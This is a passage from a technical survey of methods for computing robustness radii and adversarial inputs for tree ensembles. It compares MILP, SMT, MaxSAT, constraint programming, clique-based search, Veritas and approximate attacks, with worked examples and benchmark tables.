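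M⁺ = (sum of positive weights) − b and M⁻ = b + ε − (sum of negative weights).

*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) gives nearly the same constraints, but its constants leave out ε. This wrongly excludes inputs whose weighted sum is within ε of its highest or lowest possible value.

The leaf variables now have to be binary, because no test variables force them to 0 or 1. Each tree's leaf variables still sum to 1, and the constraint on the total score is unchanged. The distance is encoded as it was for a single leaf, so L1 and L∞ still give a MILP, L2 gives a mixed-integer quadratic program, and L0 needs one more binary variable per feature.

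### Why oblique splits slow the solver down

A MILP solver depends on the linear relaxation, which is the same program with its binary variables free to take any value between 0 and 1. The relaxation is a linear program, so it is quick to solve. Its optimum is a lower bound on the true distance, because every solution of the original program is also a solution of the relaxation. The solver has less searching left to do when this bound is closer to the true distance.

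Big-M constants loosen the bound. In the example tree, the true L2 distance from (0, 3) is 1. The relaxation of Kantchelian and colleagues' program gives a squared distance of 2/3, so its bound is about 0.82. If we encode the same tree with big-M constraints and let both features range from 0 to 5, the bound drops to 0.4. If they range from −10 to 10, the constants grow and we get only a trivial bound of 0.

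The same weakness occurs with neural networks, where researchers use big-M constraints to encode each unit. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey of that work, describes the method as simple and compact but notes that its weak bounds often make solvers slow.

Indicator constraints avoid the risk of choosing a constant that is too small, which could cut off the best solution. However, a basic relaxation drops them, so its bound is even weaker. *A diving heuristic for mixed-integer problems with unbounded semi-continuous variables* (2024) uses them despite the weaker bound because large constants cause numerical problems. For instance, a solver treats 0.99999 as 1, and with a constant of 1,000 this error lets a solution violate a test by 0.01.

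The hull reformulation has a tighter relaxation than big-M but needs more variables, because it gives every leaf its own copy of the input. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and 20 features, that means 64,000 extra variables. *Exact Hull Reformulation for Quadratically Constrained Generalized Disjunctive Programs* (2025) attributes big-M's lasting popularity partly to the fact that it adds no such variables.

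Knowing any adversarial input makes it possible to tighten the constants with less computation. If that input is at distance r in L1, L2 or L∞, no feature needs to move by more than r, so the program can narrow each feature's range, recompute smaller constants, and drop any leaf that is now out of reach.

Oblique splits also make it harder for the solver to deduce one test result from another. With axis-parallel splits, one result immediately settles others on the same feature, in every tree, whereas with oblique splits the solver often has to solve a linear program to discover a conflict. Oblique ensembles are therefore probably much harder than axis-parallel ones of the same size, but Parmentier and Vidal tested only axis-parallel forests, so their times do not measure the difference.

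### How branch and bound closes the gap

Branch and bound starts from the relaxation and gradually removes its fractional values. The solver picks a binary variable, creates one subproblem where it is 0 and another where it is 1, and solves the relaxation of each. It discards a subproblem if its relaxation has no solution, or if its bound is no better than the best integer solution found so far.

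The earlier ensemble of trees A, B and C shows the process, with an oblique split in tree A. Suppose both features range from 0 to 5 and the original input is (2, 1). Ignoring the small margins, the L∞ search with big-M constraints goes like this:

| Subproblem | Lower bound | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| No choices fixed | 0 | splits on tree B |
| Leaf B2 | 0.8 | finds (2.2, 1.8), at distance 0.8 |
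| Leaf B1 | 0.375 | splits on tree C |
| Leaves B1 and C1 | 1.5 | discards it, since 1.5 exceeds 0.8 |
| Leaves B1 and C2 | no solution | discards it |

The first bound is 0 because the relaxation can mix leaves without moving the input. It takes half of A1 and half of A3, 0.45 of B1 and 0.55 of B2, and all of C2, for a total score of 0.15. No real input has this combination. Fixing B1 removes the mixture in tree B, and reaching a total of 0 then requires at least three quarters of C1. The big-M constraint for C1 allows that only if x₁ falls to 1.625, a change of 0.375. After the last two rows, no remaining subproblem has a bound below 0.8, so 0.8 is the robustness radius.

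If time runs out, the solver still provides two bounds on the radius. The best solution found so far gives the upper bound, and the lowest bound among the open subproblems gives the lower bound. After the first three rows, for example, the radius must lie between 0.375 and 0.8, which is enough to certify the model against changes of 0.3 or to show that it fails against changes of 0.9.

Kantchelian and colleagues did not solve the problem to optimality for a boosted model of 1,000 depth-6 trees that they had trained to resist attacks. Their solver was still opening new subproblems after a day on a six-core machine. They then gave it a starting solution from a fast approximate attack and reported the best result after an hour, so those results are only upper bounds. The solver did reach optimality on their ordinary boosted model, which also had 1,000 trees but of depth 4.

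Shortening the trees gives another lower bound on the true radius. *Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (2017) addresses the closely related problem of finding the input with the highest predicted value. It cuts every tree off at a chosen depth to get an upper bound on that value, which tightens as the depth increases. In an attack, we could similarly give each cut-off node the most favourable leaf score below it. This can only make the decision easier to change, so the resulting distance can't exceed the true radius.

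### A mixed-integer program with fewer binary variables

Parmentier and Vidal designed their program, OCEAN, for counterfactual explanations, but it can compute the attack as well.

OCEAN has one binary variable for each depth of each tree, whereas the formulation by Kantchelian and colleagues has one for each distinct test. The variable determines whether the input goes left or right at that depth, whichever node it has reached. A tree of depth 5 therefore needs 5 binary variables instead of up to 31. Each node also has a continuous variable that tracks the path. The root's variable is 1, and the variables of a node's two children sum to the node's own. If the binary variable for the first depth is 1, the root's left child has the value 1 and its right child has the value 0. The binary variable for the second depth then determines which of the left child's own children has the value 1. By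 induction, exactly one node at each depth of the path has the value 1.

Additional continuous variables, ordered by threshold, keep the features consistent with these paths. These variables don't have to be binary either, because the program can recover each feature's value from them.

Parmentier and Vidal compared OCEAN with OAE, a MILP from 2015, and proved that OCEAN's relaxation is at least as tight. OCEAN's constraints are also much sparser, with 18,330 non-zero coefficients against OAE's 163,605 for a forest of 100 trees of depth 5 on the Adult data. In tests from 2021 on eight datasets with forests of this size, OCEAN took 0.5 to 3 seconds per input on average. OAE was slightly faster on the COMPAS data but slower on the rest, and exceeded the 900-second limit on two. The tests did not include Kantchelian and colleagues' encoding, so they don't show whether OCEAN is faster than it.

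### Satisfiability modulo theories

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) takes a logical formula that may contain arithmetic and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Each tree becomes a nested if-then-else expression, such as "if x₀ < 2, then (if x₀ < 1, then −2, else 1), else …", and the ensemble's score is the sum of these expressions. To test whether an adversarial input exists within distance ε, the formula requires every feature to stay within ε of its original value and the score to have the opposite sign. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such input exists.

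This formulation needs no big-M constants. It also accepts oblique tests directly, because the solver handles any linear inequality. But each query returns only yes or no, so finding the radius requires a series of queries at different distances.

*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) introduced VeriGB, an SMT tool. It stated that the literature had no method for proving the robustness of boosted models, although the 2016 MILP already covered them. More recently, *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* used the SMT solver Z3 on a boosted model with 100 trees and four features. Z3 found a violation of each of four physical rules within a second. Proving one of the rules for a constrained model took 480 seconds, because the formula had to compare the ensemble's scores at two inputs. Checking the 100 trees separately took 0.6 seconds,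 but this works only for rules that hold for a sum of trees whenever they hold for each tree, which is not true of robustness.

MACE, an SMT method for counterfactuals, queries the solver repeatedly until it has narrowed down the distance to the nearest counterfactual to within a chosen precision. In Parmentier and Vidal's tests, it took 16 to 41 seconds per input on four datasets and timed out on the other four. With a precision of 0.001, the changes it found were up to 1.2 times as large as the smallest possible in the standard forests and 7.6 times as large in one small forest. That precision is coarse if the nearest adversarial input is only a few thousandths away.

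### Maximum satisfiability

Maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) uses only true-or-false variables. A MaxSAT problem has hard clauses, which every solution must satisfy, and weighted soft clauses, which a solution may violate. The solver minimises the total weight of the violated soft clauses.

Most of Kantchelian and colleagues' encoding carries over directly. The ordering constraint p₁ ≤ p₀ becomes the hard clause "not p₁, or p₀". Other hard clauses select one leaf per tree and require the tests on its path to have the results that lead to it. The distance is the total weight of the violated soft clauses. For the example tree and the input (0, 3), the soft clauses are "x₀ < 1" with weight 1, "x₀ < 2" with weight 1, and "x₁ ≥ 1" with weight 2. Moving to leaf 2 violates only the first, for a total of 1. Moving to leaf 4 violates the first two, for a total of 2. Both totals match the L1 distances.

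The scores are harder to express. If each tree casts one vote, the solver only has to count votes. Graded scores have to be converted to large whole numbers, and comparing their sums adds many clauses. The master's thesis *Optimal counterfactual explanations for random forests with MaxSAT* found that its MaxSAT method did best on data with mostly categorical features, which are already close to true-or-false form.

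### Constraint programming

CPCF, the constraint-programming model that Khouna and colleagues introduced in 2026, gives each numerical feature one integer variable that identifies its interval. In the example tree, the variable for x₀ can be 0, 1 or 2, and the variable for x₁ can be 0 or 1. Choosing leaf 2 implies that the x₀ variable is 1, and choosing leaf 4 implies that the x₀ variable is 2 and the x₁ variable is 1. The solver looks up each interval's contribution to the distance in a table, so any norm that sums contributions over features works equally well.

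The solver makes progress by ruling out values. If it tries 0 for x₀, the implications exclude leaves 2, 3 and 4. Only leaf 1 remains, and its score of −2 is too low, so the solver removes 0 from the possible values of x₀. Every remaining value adds at least 1 to the L1 distance, which proves a lower bound of 1.

CPCF and the MaxSAT encoding both rely on a fixed set of intervals for each feature, so neither covers oblique splits. The remaining options for ensembles with oblique splits are SMT and mixed-integer programs with big-M or indicator constraints.

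### Which solver is fastest

Khouna and colleagues compared CPCF, OCEAN, MaxSAT and MACE on ten datasets. They trained random forests with hard voting, random forests with soft voting, and XGBoost models. By default, each ensemble had 100 trees of depth up to 5. For each type of ensemble, they ran 2,500 searches under L1 distance, with eight processor threads and a limit of 900 seconds per search. The times include both building the solver's model and solving it.

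MaxSAT was fastest on hard-voting forests and solved the largest share of searches on them. CPCF was fastest on soft-voting forests and on XGBoost, where it proved optimality for almost every input. CPCF and OCEAN each finished more than 99% of the 2,500 searches for each ensemble type. MACE was far behind throughout and does not support XGBoost. On soft-voting forests, MaxSAT and MACE left so many searches unfinished that Khouna and colleagues excluded both solvers from their comparison of norms.

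The median times for soft-voting forests, in seconds, were:

| Dataset | Features | CPCF | OCEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students Performance | 30 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| Seeds | 7 | 1.6 | 20.2 |
| Breast Cancer | 9 | 1.9 | 7.2 |
| COMPAS | 5 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Phishing | 30 | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| Credit Card | 14 | 3.1 | 15.7 |
| German Credit | 9 | 3.4 | 13.9 |
| Adult | 11 | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Online News | 47 | 6.3 | 41.9 |
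| Spambase | 57 | 11.6 | 61.9 |

CPCF was between 2 and 12 times as fast as OCEAN, but much of its lead comes from building the solver's model faster. Without that step, the two had very similar times on soft-voting forests and XGBoost. People measuring robustness usually attack hundreds of inputs to one ensemble and can reuse most of the solver's model, so build time matters less to them. Khouna and colleagues also found OCEAN competitive on solver time when the features had a moderate number of thresholds.

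In the 2026 experiments, OCEAN took 5 to 23 times as long as its designers reported in 2021 for forests of the same nominal size. The earlier figures excluded model-building time. The 2026 experiments also used stricter numerical tolerances, different hardware and no limits on which features could change. Times from different papers are therefore a poor guide to which solver is better.

CPCF also scaled better than OCEAN, both as the number of trees grew to 500 and as their depth grew to 8, and it found good solutions earlier in the search. Its advantage was largest under L2 on datasets with many numerical features, because OCEAN then has to solve a quadratic program. This is due to how OCEAN measures distance. Mixed-integer programming doesn't require a quadratic objective for L2, since Kantchelian and colleagues' objective stays linear, but the comparison did not include their encoding.

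The OCEAN software package now offers mixed-integer programming, constraint programming and MaxSAT as interchangeable options, so users can time all three on their own models.

Doing most of the computation in advance can save time when one axis-parallel model will receive many queries. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) first converts the whole ensemble into a list of non-overlapping labelled boxes. It then arranges the boxes of each class in a search tree, where each node stores a larger box that encloses all the boxes below it. The distance from the input to this larger box is a lower bound for the whole branch, so a query can skip any branch whose bound is no smaller than the distance to the nearest box found so far. On forests of 100 trees of depth 5, exact answers took from a few milliseconds to a few tens of milliseconds, depending on the dataset. However, the conversion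 has to finish before the first query, and a large ensemble may produce too many boxes for this to be feasible.

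## Searching the graph of overlapping leaf boxes

General solvers make little use of the shape of the leaf regions, but Chen and colleagues' 2019 verifier relies on it. The regions are boxes, and if every two boxes in a collection overlap, all of them share a common point. A program can therefore work out every possible combination of leaves from a record of which pairs overlap. The property fails for oblique splits, so the method works only for axis-parallel trees.

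### Leaf combinations as cliques

The verifier checks whether the decision can change when each feature changes by at most ε. The inputs within that distance form the L∞ ball around the original input x, and this ball is itself a box. Chen and colleagues turn the ensemble into a graph:

- every leaf whose box overlaps the ball becomes a node;
- an edge joins two nodes if their boxes overlap.

Two leaves of the same tree never overlap, so edges only join leaves of different trees. In an ensemble of K trees, a K-clique (a set of K nodes that are all joined to each other) must therefore contain one leaf from each tree. The K-cliques are exactly the leaf combinations that some input in the ball reaches, so the decision can change within ε if and only if the scores of some K-clique add up to the opposite sign.

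Suppose an ensemble consists of three axis-parallel trees, P, Q and R:

| Leaf | Region | Score |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | x₁ ≤ 0.4 | −2 |
| P2 | 0.4 < x₁ ≤ 0.8 | +2 |
| P3 | x₁ > 0.8 | +4 |
| Q1 | x₁ ≤ 0.2 | +1 |
| Q2 | x₁ > 0.2 | −1 |
| R1 | x₂ ≤ 0.6 | −2 |
| R2 | x₁ ≤ 0.3 and x₂ > 0.6 | 0 |
| R3 | x₁ > 0.3 and x₂ > 0.6 | −3 |

The input (0, 0) reaches P1, Q1 and R1, whose values sum to −3. For ε = 0.7, leaf P3 cannot be reached, and the other seven leaves become nodes. All pairs of leaves from different trees overlap except P2 and Q1, P2 and R2, and Q1 and R3. These three conflicts rule out five of the twelve combinations. The remaining seven are 3-cliques, and their highest sum is −1, for P1Q1R2 and P2Q2R1, so no change of at most 0.7 per feature can alter the decision.

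### Why checking pairs is enough for boxes

The proof starts with a single feature, where each box is an interval (l, r]. Suppose every two of these intervals overlap, and let l* be the largest lower end and r* the smallest upper end. Every interval overlaps the one that starts at l*, so every interval ends above l*. So r* is above l*, which means the interval (l*, r*] is not empty. It lies inside every one of the original intervals.

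With several features, two boxes overlap exactly when their intervals overlap on every feature. If every pair of boxes overlaps, applying the argument to each feature gives a value that lies in all the boxes' intervals for that feature. The point with these values lies in every box, because a box restricts each feature independently of the others.

The L∞ ball is also a box, so it can be added to the collection. If K leaf boxes overlap each other and each overlaps the ball, some input inside the ball lies in all K leaves.

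### Listing the cliques

Listing all the largest cliques of a general graph with m nodes can take time proportional to 3^(m/3). Chen and colleagues avoid this by storing each clique as one box, the intersection of its leaves. They then follow the tree-by-tree procedure described earlier, using only leaves within reach. They compare every stored box with every leaf of the next tree and keep the non-empty intersections. After adding the last tree, they look for a clique whose scores have a sum of the opposite sign. In the example, the procedure makes four comparisons to combine P with Q and finds three pairs. It then makes nine comparisons to add R and finds the seven cliques.

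For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues give the running time as

min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)}.

The first term counts all leaf combinations. The second comes from a general limit on the number of largest cliques in a graph of overlapping boxes. For leaf boxes, counting lower corners gives a similar limit. Each coordinate of the lower corner of a combination's box is the lower end of one of the Kn leaf boxes in that dimension, so there are at most (Kn)^d possible corners. No two combinations have the same corner, because their boxes would then overlap just above it, and the boxes of different combinations never overlap.

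For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and two features, (2Kn)^d is about 41 million. The grid of thresholds gave a smaller upper bound for the same forest, 2.4 million. With 20 features, (2Kn)^d is about 10^76, so listing every clique is practical only if few leaves are within reach.

The same check works if any other box replaces the ball. Chen and colleagues let one pixel of a digit take any value and hold the others fixed, to find pixels that cannot change the classification on their own. They could also look for a set of features that determines the prediction whatever values the others take.

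### Oblique splits and Helly's theorem

Oblique regions can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point. In the earlier three-tree example, leaves A3 and B1 share the point (3, 1.5), A3 and C1 share (0, 5), and B1 and C1 share (0, 0), but no input reaches all three. Their scores sum to +0.5, so a clique search would report a positive combination that doesn't exist.

If an input reaches K leaves, those leaves all overlap at that input and form a clique, so the graph contains every real combination of leaves. The model is therefore robust within ε if every clique has a negative sum, even when its splits are oblique. But with oblique splits, a clique with a positive sum doesn't prove that an attack exists, because there may be no input that reaches all of its leaves.

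Under Helly's theorem, which Eduard Helly published in 1923, a finite collection of at least d + 1 convex sets in d dimensions has a common point if every d + 1 of the sets share one. With two features, checking leaves in threes is therefore enough to establish that they all overlap. The survey *Helly's Theorem* (2015) calls the smallest sufficient group size the Helly number, which is d + 1 for convex sets in general but only 2 for boxes, whatever the number of features.

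The theorem doesn't give a fast test for oblique ensembles. With 20 features, the test would have to check leaves in groups of 21, and a combination of 100 leaves contains about 2 × 10^21 such groups. Solving a single linear program with the inequalities of all 100 leaves takes far less computation.

An oblique ensemble that reuses a few weighted sums with different thresholds would be an exception. *Helly-type theorems for monotone properties of boxes* (Frankl and Jung, 2025) studies regions whose boundaries face only k fixed directions. Its results imply that checking groups of k regions is enough, regardless of the number of features. Three weighted sums give six directions, since a test can bound each sum from above or below. But training usually gives each oblique test its own weights, so k is rarely small.

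L1 and L2 balls are not boxes, so Wang and colleagues first intersect the leaf boxes and then check whether their intersection lies within the allowed distance of the input.

### A bound from merging groups of trees

For large ensembles, Chen and colleagues compute an upper limit on the score instead of listing every K-clique. Throughout, the original decision is negative and the attacker wants a positive sum. The simplest limit adds up each tree's highest reachable score, ignoring conflicts between trees. If even this total is negative, no input in the ball can change the decision.

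Merging trees tightens the limit. The program divides the trees into small groups, such as pairs, and lists all the cliques within each group. Each clique becomes a new node whose box is the intersection of its leaves' boxes and whose score is the sum of their scores. The limit is then the sum of each group's best score. The program can merge these groups in the same way, and each round removes more impossible combinations. When only one group remains, its nodes are the K-cliques of the whole ensemble and the limit is the true maximum.

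In the example, the limits are:

| Trees merged | Highest possible score for ε = 0.7 | Largest ε certified |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 0.4 |
| P and Q | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.6 |
| P, Q and R | −1 | 0.8 |

The first limit combines P2 with Q1, although they conflict. Merging P and Q removes that combination, but the second limit still combines P2Q2 with R2, which also conflict. Only the last row accounts for every conflict, so its value, 0.8, is the robustness radius.

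Chen and colleagues also describe a limit that falls between the one from adding the groups' best scores and the one from merging the groups. To compute it, they put the groups in a fixed order and find the highest-scoring path that takes one node from each group, where each node must overlap the next. In the example, the path P2, Q2, R2 gives a limit of 1. This path is allowed because P2 overlaps Q2 and Q2 overlaps R2, but P2 and R2 do not overlap, so no input reaches all three leaves.

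The program turns these checks into a distance by running a binary search over ε. The search works because a larger ball reaches every leaf that a smaller one reaches, so the limit never falls as ε grows. The largest ε with a negative limit is a proven lower bound on the robustness radius.

If the program merges all the trees at every step, the search gives the exact radius to within its precision. If it stops merging earlier, a positive limit may come from a combination of leaves that no single input can reach, so the result may be too low but is never too high.

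Chen and colleagues used ten search steps. Halving the interval from 0 to 1 ten times gives a precision of about 0.001. That would be too coarse for their webspam model with ordinary training, whose average radius was only 0.00076. Such cases need a narrower starting interval or more steps.

### Results from 2019

Chen and colleagues compared the multi-level bound with the MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues on XGBoost models for nine datasets. These are their results for models with ordinary training, under L∞:

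| Dataset | Trees | Bound as share of exact radius | Time per input, multi-level | Time per input, MILP | Inputs for MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 99% | 0.001 s | 0.012 s | 500 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 86% | 0.018 s | 0.061 s | 500 |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 87% | 0.101 s | 4.64 s | 500 |
| Covtype | 80 | 79% | 3.39 s | 355 s | 50 |
| Webspam | 100 | 66% | 0.404 s | 47.2 s | 500 |
| MNIST | 200 | 100% | 5.14 s | 367 s | 50 |
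| Fashion-MNIST | 200 | 86% | 11.8 s | 1,150 s | 50 |
| HIGGS | 300 | 79% | 1.29 s | 68 min | 50 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 1,000 | 81% | 0.585 s | 23.0 s | 500 |

On HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, the multi-level method was more than 3,000 times as fast as the MILP, and its bound was 79% of the exact radius. Its bound was loosest on webspam, at 66%.

The MILP was so slow on four datasets that Chen and colleagues ran it on only 50 inputs for each, but they averaged the multi-level bound over 500. The percentages in those four rows therefore compare averages over different samples and are less reliable than the other five.

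Chen and colleagues also tried the linear relaxation of the MILP. Its bounds were only 12% to 31% of the exact radius, and on HIGGS it still took 50 minutes per input. The graph gave much tighter bounds because it never combines conflicting leaves, whereas the relaxation can combine fractions of them.

The path limit improved the bounds a little. On HIGGS it raised the share from 79% to 82% but increased the time from 1.29 to 22.1 seconds. On Covtype it raised the share from 79% to 86% and took 5.70 seconds. For models with robust training, the basic multi-level bounds were between 70% and 100% of the exact radius.

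Wang and colleagues tested the L1 version in 2020 on ensembles of 20 trees. At a fixed distance, it certified as many inputs as the MILP on four of five datasets and 0.2 percentage points fewer on the fifth. It was only two to eight times as fast as the MILP, because the MILP already took less than 0.1 seconds per input on these small models.

### Best-first search with Veritas

The multi-level method has few useful stopping points, because each level can take far more time and memory than the one before. In an example from Devos and colleagues on Covtype, with trees merged in pairs, two levels took an average of 0.43 seconds for ten inputs, three levels took 11 seconds, and four levels ran out of memory at 8 GiB after 8.5 minutes. Most of the method's computation also goes to combinations that don't affect the bound.

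Their tool, Veritas, keeps a list of partial leaf combinations, ranked by the bound described earlier for dropping them. This bound is the sum of the chosen leaves' scores plus the most that the remaining trees could add with leaves that overlap all the chosen ones, so no full combination that extends the partial one can score higher. At each step, Veritas takes the partial combination with the highest bound and replaces it with its possible extensions by one leaf of the next tree. This is the A* algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, adapted to find a maximum. When a complete combination reaches the top of the list, no other combination on the list can lead to a higher score, so its score is the maximum.

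For the example with ε = 0.9, leaf P3 is within reach and the search goes as follows:

| Combination extended | New combinations and optimistic scores | Highest score on the list |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | empty combination: 5 | 5 |
| empty combination | P1: −1, P2: −1, P3: 1 | 1 |
| P3 | P3Q2: 1 | 1 |
| P3Q2 | P3Q2R1: 1, P3Q2R3: 0 | 1 |

P3Q2R1 is complete and has the highest score, so the decision can change within 0.9. The search built only two of the nine possible combinations. For ε = 0.7, P3 is out of reach and the first extension leaves only P1 and P2, both with an optimistic score of −1. No combination can have a positive score, so the search can stop there. The multi-level method had to merge all three trees to prove this, because the limit from merging P and Q did not account for the conflict between P2 and R2.

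In the worst case, the number of combinations Veritas has to examine still grows exponentially with the number of trees, but it provides bounds on the ensemble's maximum score whenever it stops. The highest optimistic score on the list is an upper bound, and if it is negative, the model is robust within ε. The score of any complete combination is a lower bound, and if it is positive, a point in that combination's box is an adversarial input.

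To find complete combinations sooner, Veritas can multiply the remaining trees' part of the optimistic score by a weight w between 0 and 1. This favours combinations that already contain many leaves, but the first complete one found may no longer be the best. Devos and colleagues state that the true maximum is at most the score found divided by w. This bound can fail when scores are negative. For example, if w = 0.5 and the search finds a score of −1, the bound is −2, which is lower than the score already found. Adding a constant to each tree's scores so that none is negative makes the bound valid for the shifted total.

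### How Veritas compares with the earlier methods

In 2021, Devos and colleagues compared the three methods on seven datasets, using newly trained XGBoost models with the same numbers of trees and depths as in the 2019 experiments. Veritas and the multi-level method both used a binary search and returned lower bounds on the L∞ radius:

| Dataset | Inputs | Multi-level, share of exact radius | Veritas, share of exact radius | Multi-level time | Veritas time | MILP time |
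|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covtype | 500 | 56.9% | 99.2% | 2.88 s | 0.505 s | 37.3 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 900 | 86.8% | 90.8% | 0.253 s | 6.47 s | 85.2 s |
| HIGGS | 100 | 46.3% | 88.1% | 2.87 s | 1.45 s | 2,640 s |
| ijcnn1 | 500 | 90.0% | 99.5% | 2.82 s | 0.33 s | 9.31 s |
| MNIST | 900 | 83.5% | 85.5% | 4.26 s | 2.21 s | 30.2 s |
| Webspam | 500 | 68.5% | 94.7% | 1.17 s | 1.34 s | 36.2 s |
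| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 500 | 91.7% | 95.1% | 0.071 s | 1.6 s | 0.66 s |

Veritas had the better average bound on every dataset and was faster than the multi-level method on four. Its gains were largest on Covtype and HIGGS and only slight on MNIST. The multi-level method sometimes does better when time is very short, because its first level removes many conflicts without calculating optimistic scores. Veritas never used more than 150 MiB of memory.

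The multi-level bound on HIGGS was 46% of the exact radius here, compared with 79% in 2019. The two figures are compatible because the models, the inputs and possibly the merging settings were different. They show that a bound's quality on one model is a poor guide to its quality on another, even for the same dataset and number of trees.

The MILP was not the fastest of the three methods on any dataset, but it was faster than Veritas on the model that distinguishes 2s from 6s, even though that model has 1,000 trees. Devos and colleagues could not explain this. They also found the MILP faster than earlier reports suggested, which they attribute to improvements in the commercial solver Gurobi.

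In these experiments, the MILP solver's upper and lower bounds stayed far apart until just before each run ended. The MILP runs took 114 hours in total, and stopping each one once its lower bound reached 80% of its upper bound would have saved only 12 minutes. Veritas took 2.7 hours in total, and 82% of its answers were within 20% of the exact radius. Veritas was therefore much more useful than an unfinished MILP for someone who can't wait for an exact answer.

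Veritas can also find exact radii. In an experiment from their 2020 preprint, Devos and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a model classify one digit as another chosen digit. Each of the 1,260 searches used an MNIST model with 50 trees of depth 5 and allowed 10 seconds per step. In 99% of the searches, Veritas found an adversarial input and proved that none was nearer. Pixel values in this dataset are whole numbers, so Veritas only had to narrow the distance down to one whole number. It reached the multi-level method's best bound sooner in 98% of the steps, and more than 1,000 times as fast in 59%.

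The same preprint includes harder problems with no small ball to limit the search. For each of four datasets, Devos and colleagues generated 2,160 random problems in which the task was to find an ensemble's highest score under limits on some features. Veritas found the exact answer to three to five times as many of them as the multi-level method did. On HIGGS, though, Veritas's upper and lower bounds still differed by more than half of the upper bound in 31% of the problems.

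Veritas can also compare two inputs, for example to find two people who differ only in a protected attribute but receive very different scores. Devos and colleagues also used it to examine a model that predicts whether a football shot will lead to a goal. They searched for the best places to shoot from outside the penalty area, and some of the results were next to the corner flags. The data contained only 11 shots from there, and 8 of them were goals. The people who labelled the data had probably recorded most kicks from the corners as passes, and as shots only when they led to a goal or a save.

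*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) speeds up both Veritas and the MILP when they attack many inputs to the same model. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) uses a symbolic method for the related problem of measuring how sensitive an ensemble is, instead of finding the nearest adversarial input. The 2025 verification times from Gerlach and colleagues are for the MILP alone, so they do not update the comparison with Veritas.

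## Using approximate attacks when the exact one is too slow

An approximate attack visits only a small share of the leaf combinations and returns the nearest adversarial input it finds. The distance to that input is an upper bound on the robustness radius, but it may be many times larger than the radius. The tightness of the bound depends mostly on which combinations the attack visits.

### Searching regions that contain training data

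The exact region-based attack solves one small problem for every leaf combination, which is hopeless for a large forest. Yang and colleagues reduce the number of problems to a constant by letting the training data select the regions:

1. Find the training points nearest to x whose training labels differ from the model's label for x.
2. Run each of these points through the ensemble to find its leaf combination.
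3. Find the point nearest to x in each combination's region, and return the closest of these points.

Each attack on random forests used 100 training points. The method doesn't need to check for empty regions, because each region contains a training point. It also works for oblique splits, since step 3 is the same linear or quadratic program as before.

However, the paper's argument that the result is always adversarial has a gap. The argument is that the model must give each region a different label from f(x) because the region contains a training point with a different label. This follows only if the model classifies that training point correctly. Forests often misclassify some of their training data, especially when their depth is limited to five, as in these experiments.

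The attack can go wrong on the earlier ensemble of trees A, B and C, whose L∞ radius at the input (2, 1) is 0.8. If the training data include the point (2.5, 1.7) with a positive label, the ensemble gives it a score of −1.5 and misclassifies it as negative. The nearest point to (2, 1) in that point's region is (2.5, 1.5), so the attack would report a distance of 0.5, which is smaller than the true radius that an exact attack would find.

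The remedy is to select regions by predicted label. A program can run the whole training set through the model once, store the predictions, and find the nearest training points that the model labels differently from x. If the nearest such point in the example is (0.8, 2.5), the attack returns a distance of 0.9. This is a valid upper bound, but it exceeds the minimum distance of 0.8 because no training point lies in the region with the nearest adversarial inputs.

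On random forests, Yang and colleagues' region-based attack produced smaller average L∞ distances than a black-box attack on five of nine datasets. They count the other four as wins for the black-box attack, although one is a tie to three decimal places. The black-box attack's distances were 22% larger on a two-dimensional toy dataset, and the region-based attack's were 31% larger on one pair of Fashion-MNIST classes. Both attacks give valid upper bounds if the regions are filtered by predicted label, so a defender can run both and keep the smaller distance for each input.

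The same approximation was nearly exact for the nearest-neighbour classifier. On images of 1s and 7s, it gave an average distance of 0.073, compared with an optimum of 0.070. Every region of that classifier contains a training point, so the approximation can only miss regions whose training points are too far away to be on the list. In a forest, n training points occupy at most n regions, but there can be vastly more non-empty regions.

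Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's 2023 method for counterfactual explanations also searches only regions that contain data. Besides speeding up the search, this makes a suggestion to a loan applicant more likely to be realistic, because the region contains real people. Realism doesn't matter when measuring robustness, and the restricted search can miss the nearest adversarial input, which may well lie where there are no data.

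### Changing one leaf at a time

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, presented LT-Attack, a local search over leaf combinations (the name stands for "leaf tuple"). It needs no training data:

1. Take any adversarial input and find its leaf combination.
2. List the non-empty combinations that differ from the current one in exactly one tree's leaf.
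3. Among those that still have a different label from x, move to the one whose region is nearest to x.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such move reduces the distance.

The model from the start of this reference has three trees, which test x₁ > 0.5, x₂ > 0.5 and x₁ > 0.7 and output +1 or −1. The original input is (0.2, 0.2), the norm is L1, and the search starts at (0.9, 0.9), where all three trees output +1. The nearest point in that region is (0.7, 0.5), at a distance of 0.8. Flipping tree 3 would reduce the distance to 0.6, and flipping tree 2 would reduce it to 0.5. Both flips keep the sum of the outputs positive, so the search picks the smaller distance, flips tree 2 and moves to (0.7, 0.2). Any flip that would bring the point closer now makes the sum negative, so the search stops at a distance of 0.5, which is the robustness radius.

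Most trees don't need checking in step 2. Let z be the point in the current region nearest to x. If z does not touch any boundary of a tree's leaf, removing that leaf's inequalities leaves z the nearest point, because the region is convex. Replacing the leaf with another from the same tree can only add inequalities, so it can't give a point closer to x. LT-Attack therefore tries only the trees whose leaf boundaries z touches. In the example, tree 1 did not need checking at (0.7, 0.5), because its threshold of 0.5 was not keeping the point from moving closer to x.

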